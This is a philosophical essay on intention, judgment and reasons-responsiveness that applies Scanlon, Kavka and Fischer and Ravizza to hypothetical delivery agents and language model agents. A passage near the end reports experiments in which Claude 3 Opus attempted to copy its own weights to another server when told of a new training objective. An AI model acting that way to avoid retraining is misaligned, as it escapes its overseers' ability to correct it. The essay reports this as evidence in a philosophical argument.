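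Hunger, unlike an intention, does not normally go away because of what one concludes. Portmore (2014) explains in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Choice* that someone who has eaten a large meal too quickly may know she has had more than enough and still feel hungry, because the signals from her stomach take about twenty minutes to reach her brain. This is not a failure of rationality, since an ideally rational person with the same stomach would be just as hungry. But if the dispatcher learned at four that the railway had cancelled the train, saw that this made her plan pointless, and still went on intending to use the train until twenty past, that would be a failure of rationality.

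Scanlon adds that part of being such an attitude is that it "should be sensitive to a particular kind of judgment", and Copp and Sobel find "should" ambiguous. It might mean that standards of rationality are part of what makes something an intention, so a full description of intentions would have to include how they ought to behave. Or it might mean that an intention is a set of dispositions, such as being on the lookout for ways to carry it out, and that in a rational creature these dispositions change with her judgments. Copp and Sobel doubt that Scanlon meant the first, more radical view, though they don't rule it out. The difference matters for machines because experiments can show how a state is disposed to change but not, by themselves, how it ought to change.

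### Settling the question

Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, ties judgment and intention more closely together than Scanlon's definition, which makes it sound as if a person first reaches a judgment and then acquires a matching intention. On her account, someone who intends to do something has settled positively the question of whether to do it. This settling is not a separate mental event that precedes and causes the intention.

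Hieronymi (2004) had already explained this for belief in *Controlling Attitudes*. If you think the drive to the airport will take forty-five minutes and then learn that you will be leaving at rush hour, you change your belief just by working out again how long the drive will take. By contrast, when you decide to change your shoes, you form an intention to change them, but you are still wearing the old pair. Hieronymi calls the power to change an attitude by answering a question *evaluative control*. She contrasts it with *managerial control*, which we have over shoes and coffee cups and, indirectly, over our own minds. For example, a person kept awake by worry about friends driving home through a storm can phone them, and so bring herself to believe that they are safe.

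A person who has settled a question is answerable for her answer. Anscombe observed that we can ask anyone who acts intentionally why she is doing it, meaning what her reasons are. The question applies even if she has none, just as "How much money is in your pocket?" applies to someone whose pocket is empty. It does not apply if she did not know she was doing the thing. The dispatcher who picked platform 3 when platform 9 was just as good is therefore answerable for her choice, though all she can say is that she had to pick one. Hieronymi also bases praise and blame on answerability, but the account of intention does not depend on that step.

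### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) introduced a thought experiment which shows that only some reasons can settle whether to act. An eccentric billionaire offers you one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention at midnight. If you do, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink the toxin, and you are free to change your mind.

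A million dollars is well worth a day's illness, but you earn it by intending at midnight to drink the toxin, whether or not you later drink it. By the afternoon you will already have the money or have missed it, so drinking will only make you ill. Because you can foresee this at midnight, you cannot then settle on drinking. Planning to intend now and change your mind later doesn't help, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. The contract also rules out hypnosis and side arrangements such as signing away all your assets if you fail to drink. Kavka's story stops with you gritting your teeth and muttering that you will drink the toxin, and he does not say what happens next. He says only that without such tricks you cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty.

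Kavka points out that the money would be easy to earn if intentions were commands people gave themselves. He concludes that reasons for action limit what we can intend much as evidence limits what we can believe. He restricts this claim to cases where we have substantial reasons *not* to act, so it doesn't rule out the dispatcher's arbitrary choice of platform.

In Hieronymi's terms, the million dollars bears on whether it would be good to have the intention to drink, but is not a reason to drink. Anyone moved by it can intend to *get herself* to intend to drink, which is a different intention. In a more ordinary example of hers, your partner badly wants you to intend to marry but does not care about the wedding. You would gladly have the intention if you never had to go through with it, and for that reason you can't form it. Managerial control is still possible in such cases. A country that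 sees the value of intending to retaliate, but no point in retaliating, could rig its bombs to explode on its own soil unless it launched them at an attacker, which would give it a reason to retaliate. According to McHugh and Way (2022), in *All Reasons Are Fundamentally for Attitudes*, some philosophers regard considerations like the million dollars only as reasons to want the intention or to bring it about, while others accept them as reasons for intending, but of the wrong kind.

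The puzzle can also be used to test programs. Suppose the billionaire offers the owner of a delivery program a bonus if, at midnight, the program's table assigns the parcel to the night train. The programmer adds a line that writes the row a minute before midnight and deletes it a minute after. If nothing else in the program uses the row, the program won't look for transport to the station or refuse to lend the van. The row then doesn't settle what the program will do, so it isn't an intention. If the rest of the program does act on the row for those two minutes, there is a better case for calling it an intention. But a person could acquire an intention this way only with something like a hypnotist's help. A judgment-sensitive state has to respond to considerations about sending the parcel, and the bonus is only an advantage of being in the state.

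### Concluding one thing and intending another

People, too, can judge that they ought to do something without intending to do it. Nye (2009), in *Ethics, Fitting Attitudes, and Practical Reason*, gives the familiar example of someone who thinks, as the alarm clock rings, that she ought to get up, but stays in bed. She may have formed the intention to get up and failed to carry it out. But she may also have accepted every reason for getting up without ever forming the intention that should accompany her judgment.

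Scanlon's definition describes an ideally rational person, so this weakness of will does not refute it. He says only that ordinary rational creatures "generally" have the attitudes they judge warranted. According to Nye, a judgment about what to do exerts a causal pressure on us even when another inclination wins, and we would not count a state without that pressure as such a judgment. The person in bed must therefore be under some pressure to get up if they judge that they should. By the same standard, a machine that printed "I should look for a van" but was no more likely to look for one than if it had printed nothing would not have judged that it should.

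Huckleberry Finn presents a harder problem, because he responds to a reason he rejects. In Mark Twain's novel, he is helping Jim escape from slavery but believes, like everyone around him, that this amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He deliberates, finds no loophole, and resolves to turn Jim in. When the opportunity comes, he can't do it, and he despises himself for being weak. He forms the intention because of his judgment, then drops it without changing that judgment.

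Jonathan Bennett took Huck to be merely soft-hearted, which would mean that he does the right thing by accident and for no reason. On Arpaly's reading, in *Moral Worth*, Huck keeps noticing during the days on the raft, without thinking it over, that Jim talks, knows and fears much as he does. At one point he is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. He has come to perceive Jim as a person, and this is largely why he is reluctant to betray him. He therefore acts for a good moral reason, although he does not believe he is acting rightly. Arpaly calls such cases *inverse akrasia*, after the Greek word for weakness of will.

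Twain's text may not be enough to establish which reading is right, and Arpaly concedes that the verdict depends on how we reconstruct Huck's motives. But the readings differ about what he would have done in other circumstances. If he were merely squeamish, the sight of a man in chains would move him regardless of what he had learned about that man. On Arpaly's reading, Huck is moved by what he has learned about Jim. Her argument requires only that someone like this be possible, and most of us have met a person who advocates selfishness but loses sleep to help a friend.

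Derek Parfit, in a passage that Portmore quotes, says that we respond to reasons when our awareness of facts that give us reasons leads us to believe, want or do what those facts support. He adds that we may do so without knowing it. For example, a man can take an umbrella because the sky is dark without having any opinion about what counts in favour of taking one.

Defenders of Scanlon have a good answer to the umbrella case, which is that a judgment can govern what someone intends even when it never comes to mind. Scanlon accepts that people form many attitudes without reflection, but he holds that their standing judgments about which reasons are adequate usually constrain those attitudes. If the man had concluded last winter that umbrellas are useless in a high wind, he would have left his at home on a windy day without thinking about it.

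Huck needs a different treatment because his standing judgments favor the slave owner. A defender can appeal to Scanlon's account of desire. As Copp and Sobel explain it, when a person has a desire, certain considerations *seem* to her to be reasons. This seeming can be correct or mistaken, although it is not yet a belief. It may keep seeming to Huck that he has a reason not to turn Jim in, because Jim is a person and a friend, even though he judges that he should turn him in. Huck would then be irrational by his own standards but still right.

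That seems the best thing for Scanlon to say, but it concedes a good deal. If a seeming can defeat an intention that judgment supports, then reasons can affect intentions without going through judgment. The definition still holds, since an ideally rational Huck would either revise his opinion of slavery or act on it. Arpaly still requires that something in Huck treat Jim's being a person as relevant to what to do. She would give him no credit for a reflex, such as sparing Jim through a mechanism like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes.

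### Taking something as a reason

Philosophers call this *taking* a consideration *as a reason*, or treating it as one. Bridges (2023) observes in *Beyond 'Rationalism'* that when we give the reason for which someone acted, we identify something she took to favour the action. McHugh and Way make the same point about attitudes: to base an attitude on a consideration is to treat that consideration as a normative reason for it. The program that crashed on an unreadable character lost its plan because of the notice, but it did not treat anything in the notice as counting against the plan.

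If taking something as a reason meant judging that it is one, an agent would need an endless series of judgments to drop an intention for a reason. At four o'clock, the dispatcher would take the cancellation as a reason to give up the train by judging that it counts against her plan. But she presumably has a reason for that judgment too, namely that a parcel can't travel on a train that isn't running. To base her judgment on this fact, she must take it as a reason, which requires a second judgment, that the fact supports the first judgment. The second would require a third, and so on, so she would never drop the plan.

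Copp and Sobel find Scanlon's definition circular in a related way, if he meant it to say what a belief is. A belief would be, in part, a state that ought to respond to judgments about evidence. Those judgments seem to be beliefs themselves, so the definition relies on the notion it was supposed to explain. Classifying them as another kind of attitude would not help, because they would still be judgment-sensitive.

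The regress would stop if some judgments were not based on anything further. The dispatcher, for example, may just see that a cancelled train is no use to her. But if she can make that judgment without basing it on anything, it is hard to see why she couldn't take the cancellation as a reason without making the judgment.

In *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser shows what taking a consideration as a reason might involve. On his account, the agent need not think that the consideration is a reason, since people usually reason with reasons and seldom think about them. Nor must she have reflected on it earlier, because children take things as reasons without having done so, and so do adults in unfamiliar situations. But a mere tendency to agree that something is a reason is not enough. In Schlosser's example, George is still inclined to assent to racist ideas he picked up in childhood,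 but he dismisses them whenever they enter his practical thinking, so he does not take them as reasons for anything he does.

Schlosser proposes five conditions, which he considers jointly necessary and sufficient. Applied to the dispatcher, they say that she takes the cancellation as a reason to drop her plan, in her practical reasoning, if and only if:

1. she takes it that the railway has cancelled the train;
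2. this disposes her to drop the plan;
3. she is aware that it disposes her to do so;
4. she is disposed to offer the cancellation as a reason for dropping the plan when she discusses, with others or with herself, what justifies doing so;
5. the disposition in condition 4 causes the disposition in condition 2, and does so in a non-deviant way.

If she then forms an intention because she takes the cancellation as a reason, and the intention causes and guides what she does, she acts for that reason.

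None of the conditions requires a judgment that the cancellation is a reason, so the regress does not start. (Schlosser discusses a different regress, in which every end needs a further end to justify it.) Schlosser accepts that someone who meets condition 4 has an attitude about the reason, which may look like the same judgment. But people can acquire such dispositions through upbringing and imitation, without basing them on anything, and then no further taking is necessary. Judgment still has a supervisory role, since a fully rational agent would stop treating something as a reason once she judged that it wasn't one.

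The account has two weak points. First, condition 5 depends on the difference between deviant and non-deviant causes, the old problem of the climber whose grip loosens, which Schlosser leaves to other work. Second, Huck fails condition 4. Asked to justify himself, he would not mention that Jim is a person, and would probably say that he lacked the courage to do right. Schlosser also recognises a looser way of acting for reasons, in which someone's mental states explain and make sense of his action although he takes nothing as a reason. Arpaly's Huck might act for reasons in this sense, but that description understates his response to Jim. Condition 4 is probably too strict for people whose opinions lag behind their perceptions. It is more useful for asking whether the reasons an agent offers are connected with what it does.

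### Three conditions for a machine

Some philosophers argue that no machine could take anything as a reason. This section sets that argument aside. The link between judgment and intention suggests three things an experimenter could check. Here an *evaluation* is any state of the system that registers considerations for and against an option and favors one side.

- **Production.** The agent's evaluations produce its intentions. If a change in the timetable before noon makes the van come out ahead, the agent settles on the van.
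- **Revision.** When its evaluation of a means changes and the end still stands, the agent changes the means. After the cancellation it gives up the train and looks for another way to deliver the parcel.
- **Extinction.** When its evaluation finds no sufficient reason left for the end, the intention goes, along with whatever depended on it. After the recipient's message the agent does not book a van.

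In each case, the new information has to change the intention by changing the agent's evaluation. If an experimenter altered the evaluation but not the information, the intention should change accordingly. If the experimenter blocked the evaluation, the information should no longer have its usual effect. The toxin puzzle supplies a control, since a bonus for merely having an intention should not produce one. Occasional lapses would not matter, since people often stay in bed when they judge that they should get up. A machine that fails the test might still respond to some reasons by a route that bypasses its evaluations, as Huck Finn does when he helps Jim escape despite judging it wrong.

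In a program with explicit plans, the deliberation step is the natural candidate for judgment. If the recipient's message leads the program to score "cancel the order" above "continue", and the score leads it to delete the row, the score plays the same role as a judgment in a person. A program with a rule to delete the row as soon as a cancellation arrives deletes the row without comparing the options. The rule resembles one of Scanlon's standing judgments, but the programmer made the judgment. Scanlon's rational creature can assess reasons as well as be moved by them, and this program cannot assess its rule.

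Many systems trained by reinforcement learning contain a *value function*, which estimates how much reward will follow if the system goes on in a certain way. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Sparks grants that these estimates are partly like beliefs and partly like desires, as moral judgments seem to be. But they do not let the system step back from its own motivations and decide which to endorse. Sparks considers this ability essential to moral judgment, which requires being able to ask of any goal whether pursuing it would be good. Dropping a plan to use a night train requires much less. A dispatcher can conclude that a cancelled train won't get the parcels to the shop without ever asking whether the shop should have them. So a falling value estimate could serve as a judgment about means. It could also serve as a judgment that a delivery isn't worth making because nobody wants it, if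 the system has learned in training that such deliveries earn nothing. The system still cannot evaluate the reward itself. And if it works out its best action afresh at every moment, it makes evaluations but has no intention to drop.

Training can also instil an intention as a hypnotist might, a method Kavka's contract ruled out. If raters reward a system for seeming committed, training may make it committed to a plan because commitment is rewarded, regardless of the plan's merits. A person who acquired an intention under hypnosis might still drop it on seeing that it was pointless, and an experimenter would have to test whether the machine does the same.

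Two things in a language model agent could count as its judgment. One is the assessment it writes in its notes, such as "The train is cancelled, so a van is the best option." The other is a pattern of activity inside the network that favours the van before the model has written anything. An experimenter can edit the written assessment so that it recommends waiting for the next train. If the agent then waits, the assessment was guiding its plan. If it books the van anyway, the assessment was not functioning as a judgment, though something inside the network may have been. Schlosser's conditions 4 and 5 show why asking the agent for its reasons is not enough. A language model can give a sensible justification for almost any booking, so an experimenter would also need to establish whether its disposition to give that justification explains why it made the booking.

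## Reasons-responsiveness: recognising reasons and acting on them

Whether an agent dropped its plan because of a piece of news depends partly on what it would have done if the news had been different. The best-known account built on this idea is Fischer and Ravizza's (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*. They define *reasons-responsiveness*, roughly the capacity to recognise reasons and act in line with them across a range of situations. They wanted to know what control people need to be morally responsible for what they do, but most of their definitions apply to anything that chooses between plans.

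### The process behind the action

Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent can respond to reasons even if it could not have done anything else. They base this on a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In the version in Fischer's *Responsibility and the Actual Sequence* (2012), Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. If Jones showed any inclination to vote for someone other than Obama, the chip would make him decide to vote for Obama. In fact Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, and the chip only monitors him. Jones could not have voted for anyone else, but that fact plays no part in explaining why he voted as he did. Fischer concludes that it has no bearing on whether Jones is responsible.

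A delivery agent could be in the same position. Suppose its owner installs a supervisor program that would restore the night train booking if the agent tried to cancel it. This evening the train is running, the agent keeps its booking, and the supervisor does nothing. The agent could not have sent the parcel by van. Still, the planning process that kept the booking would have tried to cancel it if the railway had cancelled the train, regardless of what the supervisor would have done next.

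Fischer and Ravizza therefore ask about the *mechanism*, the process that actually led to the action, and ignore anything that would have interfered only if things had gone differently. They consider other possible situations only to describe what this process is like. Similarly, sugar in a sealed jar is soluble because it would dissolve in water, even if nobody can open the jar. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, calls the control that Jones has *guidance control*, and contrasts it with *regulative control*, which requires real access to alternatives. Guidance control also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own, a condition that belongs to the debate about free will and blame.

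### Receptivity and reactivity

An agent can fail to respond to a reason in two ways. A dispatcher who doesn't see that a train's cancellation is a reason not to send a parcel to the station lacks *receptivity*, the ability to recognise reasons. If she sees this and sends the parcel there anyway, the failure is one of *reactivity*, the ability to turn recognised reasons into choices and actions.

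A mechanism is *strongly* responsive if, whenever it operated and there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise that reason, choose accordingly and act on the choice. Moral responsibility does not require this much. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper that tests the theory against research on autism, gives the example of a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist the temptation, but steals anyway. He is surely responsible for the theft, even though the mechanism that led to it is not strongly responsive.

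*Weak* responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise. The same paper describes a shoplifter who would hold back only if a moody teenager were reading the novel *Ham on Rye* in the café next door, which he would see as a reason not to steal. He is weakly responsive, but nobody would say he governs his conduct by reasons.

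Fischer and Ravizza concluded that the strong version is too strong and the weak version too weak, and settled on *moderate* responsiveness. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out its two conditions, each of which holds the kind of mechanism fixed:

- **Regular receptivity.** There are possible situations in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and these situations form an understandable pattern. Some of the reasons must be moral ones.
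- **Weak reactivity.** There is at least one possible situation in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and, for that reason, does otherwise.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the demand for a pattern with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. She would have recognised that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. Without some further explanation, we can't understand what she is responding to. Fischer and Ravizza suggest imagining an interviewer who asks the agent about real and hypothetical cases. The agent's answers should make sense to the interviewer given the agent's preferences, values and beliefs, and they must be at least minimally grounded in reality.

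In their view, reactivity needs no pattern because it is "all of a piece". A mechanism that can act on one sufficient reason to do otherwise has the power to act on any other such reason, even if it often fails to.

### Ten late trains

Suppose a delivery agent plans to send an urgent parcel by the night train, and a van is also available. In ten separate situations, the railway announces a delay of one hour in the first, two hours in the second, and so on up to ten. The parcel is so urgent that even an hour's delay is a sufficient reason to switch to the van. For each situation, an experimenter records whether the agent recognises the delay as a sufficient reason to switch and whether it switches for that reason. The table gives the results for six agents, leaving aside the requirement about moral reasons.

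| Agent | Delays it recognises as sufficient reason | Delays it acts on | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | all 10 | all 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Tolerant | 8 (three hours or more) | the same 8 | no | yes | yes |
| Reluctant | all 10 | 1 (ten hours) | no | yes | yes |
| Erratic | 5 (one, three, five, seven and nine hours) | the same 5 | no | no | yes |
| Fixated | 1 (seven hours) | the same 1 | no | no | yes |
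| Inert | all 10 | none | no | no | no |

The erratic agent switches five times as often as the reluctant one, but only the reluctant agent is moderately responsive. The erratic agent fails because it treats a five-hour delay as too long and a six-hour delay as acceptable. If it had recognised the five longest delays instead, the total would have been the same and it would have been moderately responsive.

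These verdicts cover only the ten situations. Strong responsiveness requires success in every possible situation, so one failure refutes it, but no number of successes can prove it. Weak responsiveness requires success in only one possible situation, so a single success proves it, and an agent could still have it after any number of failures. The inert agent, for example, might switch to the van if the train derailed.

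### Fred's fire and Tony's blind spot

Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, discuss a human counterpart to the reluctant agent, an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Fred's agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house for ten years, and he has just missed his daughter's wedding. But he is even more afraid of fire, and if the house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. That single possibility satisfies weak reactivity, and he recognises reasons as well as anyone, so by the definition he is moderately responsive and therefore responsible for staying at home. Mele finds this hard to accept, because only something as frightening as a fire would get Fred to leave.

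Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred is responsible but not blameworthy. They want to distinguish him from someone whose brain is controlled by a manipulator, because his fear is strong but not irresistible. Six years later, Fischer was willing to accept a stricter reactivity condition with "spheres of responsiveness", so that a reaction to something as extreme as a fire would not necessarily count. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* also argues that responsibility requires much more responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza ask for.

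The distinction between responsibility and blame doesn't help us decide whether an *intention* responds to reasons. The reluctant agent's plan responds to a ten-hour delay but to nothing shorter, so calling it simply responsive would be misleading. The idea that an agent able to act on one reason can act on any is also less plausible for machines than for people. One will or one set of nerves may lie behind every decision a person makes to change course, but a program can handle long and short delays with separate pieces of code, so its acting on one may be no evidence that it can act on the other. It is better to report how much an agent responds, and to which reasons, than to give a single verdict.

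Todd and Tognazzini found a problem with the theory's receptivity requirement. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, he can't recognise yours. If the pattern of reasons he recognises is still understandable, the theory makes him responsible for slapping you, although he could not have seen the reason against it. If the pattern is not understandable, he isn't responsible for slapping someone else, such as Jessica, either, even though he knows that her pain is a reason not to.

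One possible repair is to say that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise them all. Todd and Tognazzini find this appealing, but the problem remains if Tony can recognise every type of reason except one, such as reasons to do with pain. They think an adequate account must at least require that the agent can recognise the reason that is *actually* present.

The same requirement applies to a delivery agent. Suppose it can recognise cancellations by nine railway companies but not by a tenth. Its overall record is excellent, but if the tenth company cancels a train and the agent's plan to use it disappears that afternoon, something other than the cancellation must have removed the plan.

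### Saying which mechanism is at work

All these tests change the situation but keep the mechanism the same, so their results depend on what counts as the same mechanism. A fire might make Fred panic. If panic is a different mechanism from the one that kept him at home, what he would do in a fire is no evidence of how that earlier mechanism responds to reasons, and Mele's example no longer works. But Fischer and Ravizza don't make this argument. They hold that the mechanism Fred actually acted on could have responded even to the reasons for going to the wedding.

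Without a principled way to tell one mechanism from another, one could reach almost any verdict about whether an agent's mechanism responds to reasons. If Fred's mechanism were "deciding whether to go out while the house is not on fire", it could never respond to a fire, because it would not operate during one. If it were "whatever goes on in Fred's head", it would respond to anything that could ever move him to act.

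Carl Ginet proposed dropping mechanisms and asking whether the agent, as he actually was at the time, would have recognised and acted on other reasons. In Frankfurt's example, this means considering Jones as he was, with the chip doing nothing. Fischer calls this a very nice suggestion but suspects that the problem will return. We would still have to say which features belong to the agent as he actually was and which only to the agent as he would have been. With Fred, for instance, we would have to decide whether to hold his calm fixed when we imagine the fire.

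### What actually moved the agent

In *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance*, Hu sets out and tries to answer a more basic objection from Carolina Sartorio. Frank shoots his enemy out of revenge, but he would not have done it if he had learned that the man had five children who depended on him. Insensitive Frank also shoots an enemy out of revenge, but he would have fired even if he had known about such children. Only Frank is reasons-responsive, yet neither victim has children and the two shootings seem to have the same causes. If what matters is the process that actually led to the action, it is hard to see how what each man would have done in other circumstances could make a difference.

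Sartorio's solution is that the two actions have different actual causes. Frank acts partly because there are no dependent children, and Insensitive Frank does not. Hu objects that this counts too many things as causes. On this view, someone who stays at home for the weekend because there are no good films would equally be staying at home because there are no violent intruders, and there seems to be no principled way to count only the relevant absences.

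Hu instead draws on David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Frank would give up his belief that his enemy should die if he had contrary evidence, while Insensitive Frank would not. If a belief is partly defined by how it would interact with other mental states, the two have different kinds of belief, even though the content is the same. Calling Frank reasons-responsive therefore gives information about the mental state that actually led him to act.

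The reply works well for programs, where one can often see the difference. Two delivery programs might both send a parcel by the night train on an evening when it is running. The first checks the timetable every hour, finds no cancellation and keeps the booking. The second has locked the booking and checks nothing. Both parcels travel on the same train, but the programs have different code and did different things that evening. The counterfactual test can detect this difference without inspecting the code.

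### Conforming to a reason without responding to it

A system can do what a reason favours in many situations without responding to that reason. A thermostat set to 18 degrees turns the heating on when the room gets colder than that. People in a cold room have a reason to heat it, so the thermostat does what the reason favours. But it also heats an empty house, where there may be no such reason, and it leaves the heating off in a cold room if someone puts a candle next to the sensor. The thermostat *conforms* to the reason as long as the sensor is cold when people have a reason to heat the room. To find out whether a system responds to a reason, an experimenter has to separate the reason from whatever normally accompanies it.

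People use shortcuts too, and these also fail in unusual cases. In *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview by Mölder (2025), the philosopher Emma Borg distinguishes habits that don't appeal to reasons at all from rules of thumb that consult limited evidence. She argues that using such rules can be perfectly rational and responsive to reasons. A dispatcher who never uses the last train when it snows follows such a rule. If the railway bought better snowploughs, she could see that the rule no longer made sense, whereas an empty house could not lead the thermostat to change its setting.

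A giant lookup table is a harder case because it need not fail in any situation. In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up everything said so far in an enormous list and giving the reply stored beside it. A delivery agent could work this way, with a row for every series of messages it might receive and the right booking next to each. If the table were complete and correct, the agent's bookings would fit the reasons in every situation. But the rows are not connected, so changing the row for a three-hour delay would leave the row for a four-hour delay the same. The machine repeats answers chosen by people who were responding to reasons when they filled in the table.

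No one could build such a table for ordinary messages. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ possible messages of 100 characters, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system that handles messages it has not encountered before must therefore do something other than look them up. It might still look up common messages, so a test that uses only familiar ones cannot rule out a table.

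Deviant causal chains can also produce a perfect record. Suppose the unreadable character that crashed the delivery program appears on every cancellation notice and nowhere else, and the program books a van by default when it restarts. The agent switches to the van after every cancellation and never otherwise, but a cancellation notice without the character would not make it switch.

### Lord on possessing and using reasons

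In *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), Errol Lord holds that to be rational is to respond correctly to the reasons one possesses. To possess a reason, an agent must be in a position to know the fact that is the reason, and also in a position to use its know-how about treating that fact as the reason it is. A trainee may know that a parcel contains a damaged lithium battery but have no idea that this makes it a fire risk. She knows a fact that is a reason not to send the parcel, but she doesn't yet possess that reason.

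To act for the reason, the agent must then *manifest* this know-how. A glass that shatters when someone drops it manifests its fragility. If a marksman sees the glass fall and shoots it just before it lands, it still shatters because someone dropped it, but it doesn't manifest its fragility. Similarly, Davidson's climber may know how to act on the fact that letting go would save her, but she isn't using that knowledge when her grip loosens. The program that crashes on an unreadable character has no such know-how.

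"Manifesting know-how" adds something to "causing in the right way", because know-how is general. If an agent knows how to treat a cancellation as a reason to change its plan, it should also do so when the cancellation is worded differently or affects another train, and the know-how should show in its search for a replacement. An experimenter can test for all of this. The lookup table is more of a problem for Lord, because he explains the know-how partly through dispositions to do what the reason supports, and a complete table would have all of these. To exclude the table, he would have to add that the dispositions have a common source, so that changing how the agent treats one delay would tend to change how it treats others.

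An agent may act on know-how that belongs to someone else. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) argues that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, but that it would not be responsible for its actions if it relied on deferring to others' moral judgment. A delivery agent that asks its owner what to do about every fire risk will make good decisions by using the owner's know-how about fire and its own know-how about when to ask.

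### The choice of mechanism in a language model agent

In a language model agent, the mechanism could be the network's weights, a single run of the model, or the model together with its tools and memory. The weights are the numbers set during training, and the same weights may operate thousands of agents at once. One agent may have instructions to change bookings whenever a train is late, and another may have instructions never to change them. If we hold only the weights fixed, both agents use the same mechanism. That mechanism will respond to almost any reason in some situation and ignore the same reason in another, so it easily qualifies as weakly responsive but cannot qualify as strongly responsive.

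A single run also includes the instructions and everything the model has read and written so far. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, follows Beckmann and Butlin in treating this "virtual instance" as the most coherent subject, because information, beliefs and intentions carry over from one step of a conversation to the next. The widest option also includes the software around the model. It would fit Stout's (2012) view, in *Mechanisms that respond to reasons*, that agents themselves are mechanisms that respond to reasons.

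Whether we find responsiveness to reasons can depend on which of these we choose. Suppose a parcel is booked on a train, and a notice arrives saying the train is cancelled. The model reads the notice and decides to book a van, but the booking tool rejects the request because the account has no credit, and the software moves on to the next task. The run recognised the reason and made the right choice, but the whole system, which also recognised it, left the parcel booked on a cancelled train. If instead a short script cancels the train booking and orders a van before the model sees the notice, the whole system has changed its plan without the model recognising the reason.

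To assess whether an intention responds to reasons, the mechanism should include whatever stores the plan and whatever revises it. The weights do not contain a plan about tonight's parcel, although they help to explain how a run will treat one. If the plan exists only in the conversation, the mechanism should be a single run. If the agent keeps its plan in a file that it rereads every hour, the mechanism also includes the file and the software that loads it. The booking tool is not part of the mechanism, just as a dispatcher's telephone is not part of her judgment. By this definition, the agent in the first case responded to the cancellation and then failed to carry out its new intention.

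Language models also raise a difficulty that the original definitions do not address. Developers usually have the model choose each word partly at random, so an agent restarted from the same point with the same notice may book a van one time and keep the train the next. There may then be no single answer to what the agent *would* do, only a rate. Suppose it books a van in 1 per cent of trials with the notice. In 1,000 independent trials, it has about a 99.996 per cent chance of booking a van at least once. Such a booking would not be evidence of even weak responsiveness if the agent also booked a van 1 per cent of the time when the train was running normally, so the experimenter has to compare the two rates.

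### The argument that weak responsiveness is enough

In November 2026 Sekatskaya argued that current reasoning models are "emergent agents", partly because they are weakly reasons-responsive. Her five conditions for digital agency include weak responsiveness, initiating action and keeping a stable personality. Citing Fischer and Ravizza's definition, she holds that weak responsiveness is sufficient for both humans and machines, and that present language models arguably show some of it. Her main example is how they balance the demands to be helpful, honest and harmless. If a friend who has written a mediocre novel wants your opinion, you can't be both a completely honest critic and a helpful friend. A model in that position has to compromise, and she thinks no exact algorithm could do this without tracking what people want.

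The citation does not support the claim that weak responsiveness is sufficient, because Fischer and Ravizza reject the definition as too weak in the next chapter of their book. Sekatskaya could reply that they were asking what moral responsibility requires, while she is asking what agency requires, which may be less. But the fixated agent, which changes its plan for a seven-hour delay but for no other delay, is also weakly responsive. Even setting responsibility aside, it would be odd to say that reasons guide this agent's plans. Elsewhere, Sekatskaya describes the same condition as a capacity to "recognize, evaluate, and regulate" behaviour in response to facts, and responding to a reason in one favourable situation is far from enough to establish that capacity.

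Her claim that models already have weak responsiveness is much easier to accept, and may even be too modest. A model that handled the novel well would probably adjust its answer if the friend were sending the manuscript to a publisher in the morning, or had asked only about the spelling. If its answers changed sensibly across many such variations, it would show regular receptivity. One good compromise doesn't establish this, since the model may have picked up how people usually write to their friends. It could then have the same weakness as the thermostat, tracking the tone of such letters rather than the considerations behind them.

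Sekatskaya also asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons should not respond to its own. But one can track another person's reasons without being moved by them. A detective may understand exactly why a thief stole a painting and have no reason to steal one. The delivery agent must both recognise that the recipient no longer wants the parcel and treat this as counting against its own plan.

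Sekatskaya's better evidence comes from experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) with Claude 3 Opus, by now an old model. In one setting, she reports, the model tried to copy its own weights to another server 35 to 80 per cent of the time when it had information about a new training objective, and 0.5 per cent of the time when it did not. A difference that large suggests the information affected what the model did. But it concerns only one kind of consideration, so it supports weak responsiveness and leaves open whether there is a wider pattern of responsiveness.

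Her evidence also does not match her choice of subject. If the agent is a single run, a pattern across many conversations may belong to the model in general and not to any one run. Fischer and Ravizza's definitions allow for this, because they require only that the same *kind* of mechanism operate in each situation. An experimenter can meet that condition more exactly with software than with a person. She can save a run at four o'clock with its instructions and notes, make ten copies, and give each a different notice about the train.

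## What a reason is: fact, mental state or represented content

The delivery agent receives a notice that the railway has cancelled the night train, and it drops its plan to use that train. We would naturally say its reason is that the railway cancelled the train. But suppose a clerk sent the notice by mistake and the train is still running. The agent has the same information and does the same thing, but its reason can't be the fact that the railway cancelled the train, because the railway didn't cancel it.

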